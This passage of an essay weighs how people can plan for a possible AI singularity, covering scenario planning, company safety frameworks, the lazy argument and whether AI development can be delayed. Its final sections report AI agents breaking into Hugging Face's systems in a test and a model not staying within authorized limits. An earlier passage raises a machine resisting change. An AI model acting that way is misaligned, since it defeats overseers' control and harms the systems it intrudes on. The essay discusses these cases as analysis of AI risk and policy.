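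The example also assumes that there are only two futures and that the choice of plan does not affect which one happens. Most importantly, it assumes that the government knows the scores. If the government cannot tell whether plan A would score 10 or −10 in a fast takeoff, because the laboratories might make the takeoff safer or might help to cause it, then the government cannot calculate regret and again faces complex cluelessness.

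### Scenarios and warning signs

A planner who considers only two futures may overlook the one that happens. In his 1998 commentary, Porter proposed a way to find more. The planner first collects all the existing stories about the singularity, including those in which it never comes, and looks for the questions on which their assumptions differ, such as how fast the takeoff is or whether people can copy their minds into computers. The planner then draws a matrix with an axis for each question. Each cell is one combination of answers, and an empty cell is a future that nobody has thought through yet.

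With five questions and three possible answers to each, such a matrix has 3⁵ = 243 cells, far more than anyone can plan for. Vinge liked the idea and said that a science fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell, but he noted that scenario planners sometimes do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told a computing conference not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He offered four scenarios instead. In the first three, the exponential growth in computing power either collapses, levels off, or continues long enough to produce a singularity. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. Vinge admitted that scenarios do not cover every surprise, but he hoped they would leave people more flexible than betting everything on one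 vision of the future.

Scenarios can also suggest precautions cheap enough to take without knowing how likely a disaster is. In one scenario, growth collapses because a disaster destroys the world's microchips, and almost everything that depends on them stops working. Vinge therefore suggested encouraging hobbyists who build devices without semiconductors, which would cost very little. He thought they might save civilization, though he did not expect them to save a large number of lives.

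Scenarios can also help people work out in advance which signs would suggest that one of them is happening. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) lists symptoms of a future in which nobody learns to write the necessary software. Large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would lose interest in faster hardware because they could not exploit it, and manufacturers would then stop improving it, even if physics still allowed progress.

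A symptom is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Vinge noticed this in 1998, when he pointed out that some software disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity. If the chance of seeing such disasters is, say, 90 percent when progress is stalling and 60 percent when it is not, seeing them multiplies the odds of a stall by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Vinge thought the way people create software would be a better sign. If they kept specifying every step, progress would probably stall, but if they turned to methods that resembled biology, a singularity was likely. If the chance of such a change is, say, 80 percent on the way to a singularity and 20 percent otherwise, seeing it multiplies the odds of a singularity by four.

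Developers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and demand for advanced chips has grown enormously. This is strong evidence against the stall Vinge described, but weaker evidence for a singularity, because progress could still level off for another reason. Warning signs also help only if they come early enough, and a hard takeoff might happen without any. Vinge thought such a takeoff could even be a side effect of an innocent experiment.

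### Work that is useful in many futures

Vinge's 2007 talk also contains an argument for long-term planning that works even for people who accept his opaque wall. He said that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But if no singularity happens, plans that look more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. So one can plan for that case:

Value of plan = P(no singularity) × value if there is none − cost

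If the chance of a singularity is 80 percent, and a plan costs 5 and is worth 100 if no singularity happens, the plan's expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. This calculation counts the plan's effects after a singularity as zero, which is reasonable if we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so that they cancel out in expectation.

He described three futures without a singularity. In one, the great powers again threaten each other with nuclear destruction. In another, which he called the Golden Age, the population falls peacefully and everyone attains a high standard of living. In the third, the Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and noted that we know almost nothing about how long a recovery would take, because we have only one history to learn from.

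Vinge's main recommendation was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. To make this possible, he wanted space programmes to cut the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, by at least a factor of ten. He thought settlements would probably matter if there was a singularity too, though in ways we cannot conceive. Settlements therefore look like a robust plan, but Vinge conceded that cheap access to space comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction. He accepted what he hoped would be a small short-term risk for greater long-term safety. Settlements would also be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people into space.

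In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended choosing work that looks good across a wide range of scenarios and values, because it is easy to be wrong about whether a piece of work helps. He singled out strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations," ideas that could reverse our view of what to do. He also singled out building capacity, which means having capable people and well-run organizations that take the future seriously and can act when they learn more.

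Capacity is valuable because it postpones part of the decision. A town that trains firefighters does not have to know which house will burn. Training AI safety researchers is riskier than training firefighters, because they often learn how to make AI more capable, and some of them may go on to do so. Bostrom was aware of this danger and wanted people in the field to be altruistic and careful about the truth. His advice leaves a planner with fewer things to predict, but the planner still has to judge what these people will do with their skills.

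### Promises that depend on measurements

London's flood defences show how to plan a century ahead without a reliable forecast. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how high to build the walls along the river. Walls that were too low would let historic parts of the city flood as the sea rose, and walls that were too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not predict local conditions that far ahead. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* uses the project to illustrate deep uncertainty, in which people are very unsure how likely different futures are, what their options would lead to, or how good those results would be. The planners left some decisions for later. Engineers keep measuring the sea level and other indicators, and use the results to decide when to begin the next works.

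Some AI companies have adopted rules of the same form. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises to take certain precautions if a model has it. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point. But the rules work only if the tests detect the capability before it does harm, the precautions are ready in time, and the company keeps its promise even when doing so is expensive.

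The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for one that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI had said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next flagship model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls.

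On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

So the designation affected who could use the model and for what. The first Critical model came about seven months after the first High one, so a company that needed a year to prepare safeguards for the Critical level would have had to start about five months before it reached the High level. OpenAI also set the thresholds and judged the safeguards itself, so its decision to release Astra is not independent evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

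Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. A new version took effect in February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and risk reports.

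The change can be defended on the grounds that if one company stops and its rivals do not, the most capable models may soon come from companies that take fewer precautions. But this was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when competition gives companies a reason not to. The flood planners do not have this problem, because the Thames will not rise faster if London takes longer to build its walls. A company's promise to stop may therefore need to depend on its competitors' actions as well as its own models' capabilities, but such a promise protects the public less.

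### Collingridge's dilemma

All these methods rely on learning more before it is too late to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is difficult. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. For example, a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The effects of cars on cities are now obvious, but rebuilding the cities would be very hard.

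One reply is that there may be a useful period in between. Let t run from 0, when a technology is new, to 1, when it is fully established. If people's knowledge of its effects is t and their freedom to change it is 1 − t, then the influence they can use well is roughly

influence = t × (1 − t)

This is zero at both ends and peaks at 1/4 in the middle. Real technologies will not follow this formula exactly, but the reply is sound as long as we gain knowledge while we still have some freedom to act. How much it helps depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the middle period could last for years, while in one of 100 hours it would be too short to convene a committee.

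People can also sometimes make changes late. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and nearly every car ran on it, but governments eventually banned it because it was poisoning people. The delay did great harm. With a powerful machine, late correction could also be impossible, because the machine might resist being changed if the argument for instrumental convergence is right.

Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and systems in which mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix, rather than relying on foresight. For example, a hospital that knows little about how an AI system will behave can try it on one ward and keep its old procedures running, so that it can go back to them the next morning. It would lose that option if it dismissed the staff who know those procedures.

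## Whether planning is pointless if the singularity will happen anyway

Planning is useful only if what people do can change what happens. In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead, a member of the Extropians mailing list, asked whether people's actions could affect the singularity.

### Burkhead's question

At the end of March 1999, Yudkowsky, who had been looking for money, told Burkhead that reaching the singularity takes "time, brains, and money", and that money was the scarcest. A week later, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he announced a mailing list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to help bring the singularity about. Burkhead then asked whether the singularity would happen "regardless of what any particular person does or does not do". If so, he saw no reason to spend his own time and money on making it happen, and thought it would make more sense to work on things that depended on what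 he did.

Burkhead was something of a sceptic. In a post on 4 April, he had just written that the process "will proceed at its own pace", and another member, John Clark, later recalled him giving all his reasons why there would be no singularity. His question was awkward for anyone who called the singularity certain and still asked for donations.

The people who replied did not agree that a singularity was certain. One, signing only as Dan, wrote that it was "trivially contingent", since there were enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone, but that some species would inevitably reach it. Jason Spencer answered that this might be true of the universe but was hardly true of Earth. If 10,000 planets each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of a singularity, the chance of at least one singularity is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent, but the chance on any particular planet is still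 0.1 percent.

Yudkowsky called the singularity "absolutely contingent", because it would never come if "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines, ate the planet first. He thought that it would eventually happen if anyone survived, and that without it someone would eventually destroy the world. Suppose he was right, and that each year there is a 3 percent chance of a singularity and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The chance that the singularity comes first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. If people halve the yearly risk of extinction, that chance rises to 3/(3 + 0.5), or about 86 percent. So even if there are only two possible endings, people may be able to influence which one happens.

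Dan Clemmensen wrote that "the Singularity is inevitable, but its timing is not", and gave three reasons to work on it. The singularity will do little for people who die before it occurs, and Burkhead might be one of them. A war, a plague or a comet might come first. People might also be able to influence its course or ease the transition, and if they can, doing so would be "the last and most important job for humanity". He doubted that they could, but he thought the question needed deeper thought.

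If a comet may come first, the singularity is not inevitable, so Clemmensen's second reason contradicts his opening claim. His reasons can also conflict with each other, because the danger of dying first is a reason to hurry, while influencing the course of the singularity may take time. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.5 percent chance each year of wiping out humanity. Bringing the singularity forward from thirty years away to twenty raises the chance that people survive to see it from 86 to 90 percent. But if hurrying also cuts the chance that it goes well from 60 to 50 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 0.86 × 0.6, or 52 percent, to 0.90 × 0.5, or 45 percent.

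### What is still open when the event is certain

Burkhead's argument can be put like this:

1. The singularity will occur whatever I do.
2. If something will occur whatever I do, I waste any time and money I spend on making it occur.
3. So I would waste any time and money I spent on making the singularity occur.
4. It makes more sense to spend them on things that depend on me.
5. So I should spend nothing on the singularity.

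The third step follows from the first two, if we ignore the date. The conclusion does not follow, because a person can spend money on the singularity without trying to make it occur, for example by paying for research on how to control the machines. The argument would need the much stronger premise that the timing, course and results of the singularity are also fixed whatever anyone does. That premise does not follow from the inevitability of the singularity itself. A woman who is nine months pregnant will give birth whatever anyone does, but a good midwife can still make a great difference to how the birth goes.

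Suppose that the singularity is certain, that a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and that the chance of a good outcome is 0.5. A plan that costs 1 would raise this chance to 0.6. The two choices are then worth

without the plan: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

with the plan: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 59

The plan gains 9, even though the singularity is certain in both cases. It would still be worth carrying out if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one percentage point.

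In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original version of his article, Vinge (1993) asked separately whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive. He thought it was unavoidable because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that if one country forbids it, someone else will get it first. But he added that people start the process, and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so make things happen in less harmful ways.

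Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity because of competition, which also threatens this freedom. He considered building rules into a superhuman mind, but argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. If competition determines both whether people build superhuman machines and what kind they build, the initial conditions matter less. But competition need not determine the result. Competition between carmakers favours cheap cars, but new cars have seat belts because governments require every maker to fit them. Vinge could reply that governments compete too, so the size of this freedom depends on how far rivals can agree on rules.

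People can also be too confident that the outcome will be good. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom criticizes the view that things have always improved and will continue to do so. He points out that even if past progress was to some extent inevitable, this does not guarantee that it will continue. Past progress may also have been luck. Even if life died out before intelligence evolved on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, any intelligent beings on the rest would still look back on a long series of successes.

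### If you are fated to recover

Someone might say that the outcome is inevitable because everything is. Ancient philosophers knew an argument of this kind as the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all. Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), states it roughly as follows:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
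2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noted that the argument works just as well without the word "fate" if we start from the idea that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. Course notes for the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* point out that the argument applies to just about any future event and concludes that nobody should bother to do anything that has a downside. Someone who used it to reject planning for the singularity would therefore also have to give up looking before crossing the road.

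Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that fate determines everything, but he rejected the argument that action is therefore pointless. He said that some results are fated only together with the acts that produce them. Even if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman, and even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must still have an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover because of it.

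The idle argument confuses the claim "you will recover" with the claim "you would recover whether or not you called a doctor." The second claim also covers what would happen if you acted differently, so it may be false even if the first is true and always has been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that a patient's recovery can be causally determined even though the patient would have died without treatment.

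Chrysippus accepted that acting is pointless when a result will occur no matter what we do. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day, but O'Keefe (2024) says in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* that this example doesn't fit, because the date depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die someday, since he is mortal.

People who are certain about the singularity therefore have to say whether their prediction depends on what people do. If the singularity is certain only because thousands of researchers will keep working on it, they cannot all stop on the grounds that it is certain. A confident prediction that it will go well may also depend on people working to make it go well, just as a prediction that an iron bridge will stand for fifty years depends on someone continuing to paint it.

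The philosopher Carneades was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if everything follows from earlier causes, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since some things clearly are in our power, he concluded that not everything is fated. The Stoics thought that an act could be both determined and effective. For example, a man may be determined both to think carefully about a job offer and to accept it, but he might not have accepted it without thinking. Hildebrandt mentions recent attempts by Brennan and Lockie to defend versions of the lazy argument. But if determinism made planning pointless, it would make planning dinner pointless too, so it gives no special reason to stop planning for the singularity.

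The Stoics also compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which can walk or be dragged but will go where the cart goes either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Chrysippus probably did not mean that our decisions affect only how a fixed result comes about. But even on that reading, the dog has a reason to walk, because being dragged hurts. Similarly, people buy coats even though they cannot prevent winter. Planning for an inevitable outcome is pointless only if how well people cope with it is also inevitable.

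### Work that seems wasted either way

Another argument reaches the same conclusion without mentioning fate. If the singularity goes well, our work on it was unnecessary, and if it goes badly, our work failed. Either way, we would have been better off doing something else. With the values from the earlier example, the possible results are:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work on it | 99 | −1 |
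| Do not work on it | 100 | 0 |

Working is worse by 1 in both columns, so not working is what decision theorists call the dominant option, the one that is better whatever happens. But if working raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, it is worth 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × (−1) = 59, while not working is worth 50. The argument for choosing the dominant option fails here because it compares the choices within each column and leaves out how the choice changes the chance of ending up in that column. The idle argument has the same flaw, with the doctor's fee as the cost.

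The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to explain this mistake in *The Logic of Decision*. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post, describes his example. A country can arm or disarm, and there will be either war or peace. A pacifist may think that disarming is better in both cases, because nuclear weapons make a war more terrible and are a waste of money in peacetime. The values might be:

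| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0 | 90 |
| Disarm | 20 | 100 |

Disarming dominates. But suppose the weapons deter attackers, so that the chance of war is 10 percent if the country arms and 50 percent if it disarms. Arming is then worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81, and disarming is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, so a country that followed the dominance argument would choose the worse option.

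Jeffrey said that the argument is correct only with the extra premise that the probabilities are the same whichever act the country chooses. A supporter of disarmament could defend this premise by arguing that nuclear weapons make deliberate war less likely but accidental war more likely by the same amount. If the chance of war is 30 percent either way, arming is worth 63 and disarming is worth 76, so the country should disarm.

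The dominance argument against planning depends on the same premise. It works only if a good outcome is equally likely with and without the plan. People disagree about whether that is true, and anyone who already knew it was would not need the argument.

Jeffrey's solution was to weigh each result by its probability given the act, as in the formula for the value of a plan. *Decision*, a later book chapter by Jeffrey, discusses a complication, which is that an act can be a symptom of a condition without causing it. For example, people who buy smoke alarms may have fewer fires, but if this is because they are careful, giving an alarm to a careless smoker will not prevent a fire. Similarly, a world whose governments plan for the singularity may be more likely to get a good outcome only because its governments are careful. The ten percentage points in the example should therefore include only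 the change the plan itself would cause.

### If someone else would do it

Burkhead asked about "any particular person", which makes his question harder to answer. A large research programme may change the outcome, but one person's contribution may be too small to matter, or someone else may do the same work if they do not.

Suppose the plan in the example needs 10,000 people who contribute equally. Each of them raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.001 percentage points on average and bears one ten-thousandth of the cost. The average contribution is therefore worth 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 and costs 0.0001, the same ten-to-one ratio as the whole plan. In practice, most contributions may achieve nothing while a few decide the result, but if nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter, the average is still the right estimate for each.

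The size of the contribution does matter to someone who counts only their own benefit. Suppose a good outcome would be worth $1 million to a woman, and a year of her work would raise its chance by 0.001 percentage points. The work is worth $10 to her, so she should not give up a $50,000 salary for it. If a million other people would benefit as much as she would, the work is worth about $10 million in total. Burkhead's objection is much stronger for a selfish person than for someone who cares about others. Governments also have a reason to pay for such work, since few people would do it for their own benefit.

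The objection that someone else would do the work is harder to answer. How much a researcher adds by taking a job depends partly on what the next candidate does instead. For example, she might do work worth 10 in a job where he would have done work worth 9. If he finds another job in the field and does work worth 4 there, her joining the field raises the total from 9 to 14, so she adds 5. If he leaves the field, she adds only 1 and might achieve more elsewhere.

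A replacement may also come too late. If someone else would have made the same discovery two years later, the researcher has brought it forward by two years. That could matter a great deal if the takeoff is one year away, though it may not matter much if the takeoff is thirty years away.

Even if each person is replaceable, everyone together may not be. Suppose twenty passengers are pushing a stalled bus, and fifteen would be enough. Any one of them can stop without making a difference, but if all twenty stop, the bus stays where it is. So even if the singularity will happen whatever any one person does, it doesn't follow that it will happen whatever people do together. A passenger who can see the other nineteen pushing may reasonably rest, but a government that can regulate every company in its country is in a different position.

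Vinge's argument about competition implies that some people are more replaceable than others. If one company stops building more capable machines, another has a strong reason to continue. Others are less likely to do work that brings no commercial or military advantage, such as studying dangers that would appear only after a takeoff. Companies will do some safety work for profit because customers do not want machines that ignore instructions, so people who do that work are partly replaceable too. But Burkhead himself advised working on things that depend on what one does. A person who accepts both this advice and Vinge's argument should leave building the machines to others and look for neglected work that could improve the outcome.

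### When the objection succeeds

The inevitability objection succeeds against a plan if the plan makes no difference to anything the planner cares about, including when the singularity comes and how well people cope with it. It also succeeds if the plan makes some difference but too little to justify the cost. This can happen in several ways:

- The plan aims only to make the singularity occur, and it would occur at about the same time anyway.
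- The results are fixed, and nobody can do anything to cope with them better.
- Someone else would do the same work equally well and equally soon, and would do nothing useful if the planner did it instead.

Doubt about whether people can influence the outcome is not enough to make planning pointless. Suppose Clemmensen thought there was only a 20 percent chance that they could. If they can, the plan in the example raises the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, which is worth 10, and if they cannot, it achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so it is still worth carrying out. The plan would be a waste only if the chance that people can influence the outcome were below 10 percent.

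To choose between plans for the singularity, people have to treat the stakes as finite and estimate how much each plan would change the probabilities. If the stakes were infinite, because the singularity might bring immortality, even the smallest chance of influencing the outcome would seem to justify any plan. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* describes an objection to this kind of reasoning in Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Its author learned the objection from the philosopher Alan Hájek. If the reward is infinite, a strategy with a 99 percent chance of leading to belief has infinite expected value, but so does having a beer, as long as there is some tiny chance that the beer will lead to belief. Likewise, if the singularity's stakes were infinite, a careful research programme would have the same expected value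 as a beer that had some tiny chance of leading to a good singularity.

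## How far the course of AI can be stopped, delayed or redirected

The inevitability objection assumes that people cannot change how AI develops. Someone who calls superhuman AI inevitable could mean that any of these is fixed:

- whether anyone will ever build it
- when they will build it
- in what order it and other technologies will arrive, including ways of controlling it
- whose hands it will be in

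A technology that can't be stopped can sometimes still be delayed or redirected. By 1940 physicists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, and perhaps someone would have built one eventually. But the date depended on how much governments spent, and a different German programme might have changed who got the bomb first.

### The case for inevitability

The case starts from Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban, even if every government was in deadly fear of the threat.

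Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further. These three critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their argument is roughly this:

1. When the prerequisites for a technology exist, people soon invent it.
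2. There is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so different societies end up with the same technologies.
3. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, nobody can prevent it for good.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers will offer such advantages.
5. So people will build it, and anyone who declines to help is only waiting for others to do it.

To support the first premise, they point out that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Such cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so we can't infer from this example what happens when most of the people who could develop a technology decide not to.

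A technology that will arrive "soon" may still be years away. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that Alexander Fleming saw what mould does to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

In support of the second premise, Barnett and colleagues observe that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies after more than 10,000 years apart. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. He rejects the explanation that they lacked suitable animals, because people can push carts. A defender could say that the Aztecs would have built carts eventually, but the date could still vary by centuries.

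The third premise matters most. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power is easy to give up because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nuclear weapons are hard to give up because nothing else does what they do. Drago objects that nobody could ever refute this premise, because whenever people give up a technology, one can say that its advantages weren't overwhelming after all. To test the premise fairly, we would have to judge a technology's advantages before looking at whether people gave it up.

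Nuclear weapons pass that test, but they support only part of the conclusion. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay arguing that superintelligence is not inevitable, mentions that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted nuclear weapons. None of the three has them today, and only nine countries do. People failed to prevent the bomb from being built, but they had considerable influence over which countries have it.

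Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. If people can delay some technologies more than others, they can change the order. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2032 and a defence against it in 2035. If people delayed only the dangerous technology by five years, the defence would arrive first.

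Their essay ends by arguing that full automation is desirable and inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Vinge had warned in 1998 about presenting an outcome as both desirable and inevitable. Yudkowsky had made an eloquent case that the singularity was good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge was suspicious because he felt so strongly drawn to it. He replied that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, and that together they persuade people whether or not either is true. He added that sometimes both are true.

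It is best to check claims about whether superintelligence would be good or bad separately from claims about whether it can be prevented, because neither is evidence for the other. This also applies to arguments for prevention, such as *On Inevitability*, which presents superintelligence as ruinous and preventable. Anyone who believes it would be ruinous has a strong motive to believe it can be prevented.

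### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces on them are weaker than most people think. She begins with technologies that nobody wants. If a superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, it is worth nothing to them, so no economic force pushes them to build it and they would do so only by mistake.

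Mistakes may be likely, though, when many people get to decide. Suppose ten companies could each build such a machine, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. A company that cannot sell a vaccine in the United States loses much of its reason to develop one, but an AI company can profit from a model without selling it, by using it in its own research.

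In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and most of the research then went ahead. The pause lasted less than a year, but it changed how biologists did the work. It was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be, because few laboratories could do the experiments and nobody had yet invested billions of dollars in them.

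Human cloning is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues, who admit it looks like a genuine counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. They reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is a fair reply, because even an exceptionally gifted clone would have to grow up and be educated first, while a company can earn money from an AI model in the week of its release.

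AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example to cool the planet, and values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with its rivals, so it does not fall behind them by waiting, whereas AI companies and governments believe they would fall behind if they delayed AI.

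Grace thinks people also tend to treat any pressure as irresistible, and to assume that if they cannot stop AI forever, they cannot delay it at all. None of these cases shows that people could give up superintelligence permanently, but several show delays of years or decades. A ten-year delay would be very valuable if the work on controlling the machines takes eight years.

AI development is concentrated and expensive, which makes it easier to restrain than that of most technologies. *On Inevitability* points out that two companies in the same city lead the field and must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward. It recommends attaching a number of years to any claim of inevitability, because almost anything may happen within a million years, and that is no reason to do it now.

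The bottleneck may not last. If the cost of training a dangerous system halved every nine months, as the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 did, a system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $2.4 million in nine years. A limit on the computing power that companies may use would therefore have to become stricter, and governments would have to enforce it on many more people.

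### If everything arrives, the order still matters

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*, holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is weaker than Vinge's claim that if the singularity can happen, it will, because it applies only if the work continues. It also sets no date, so someone can accept it and still think that a treaty could postpone superintelligence for a century.

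Bostrom combined the conjecture with a policy of differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. For example, he thought superintelligence should probably come before advanced nanotechnology, because a well-controlled superintelligence could protect us from the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round.

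Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence brings a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that nanotechnology brings a 10 percent risk unless a superintelligence is there to manage it. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

But the order can also affect when superintelligence arrives. If putting nanotechnology first gave researchers thirty more years to work on controlling superintelligence, and this halved the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. The better order then depends on how much the extra years would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

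Drago's main example of differential development is renewable energy. Governments subsidized solar and wind power for decades while they were too expensive to compete, and now they can compete. He wants people to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He thinks this has to happen soon, while workers still have money to spend on such tools.

The example shows that people can change which technology becomes cheap first, but energy is a relatively easy case because solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity. Customers do not buy research on controlling AI as a substitute for more capable AI. Some work is also hard to classify as research on control or on capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful, and the profits can pay for a more powerful model.

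### What one company can do

Several AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, which provides direct evidence of how much restraint is possible and what it achieves. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it announced another pause and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

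OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. But the delay was short, as Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on 19 November, less than eight weeks after that report.

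Anthropic postponed a much earlier stage of the work, the main training of its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from work on making models more capable to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

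Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check any of this, because Anthropic chose the original date and will decide when the work is good enough to continue. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in an investor document before it sold shares to the public. The article accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic delayed its training, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved safety.

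Even a real delay has a limited effect on the world. If a company pauses and its rivals do not, then

delay of the most advanced AI = the smaller of the company's delay and its lead over the next company

The leading AI company can slow down without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If the company waits six weeks but a rival would have caught up in four, the best model in the world is delayed by only four weeks.

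Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a delay lasts only until rivals catch up, one American company can delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most, and all of them together by up to about a year. The actual delay could be somewhat longer, because rivals learn from the leader's products and would have less to copy.

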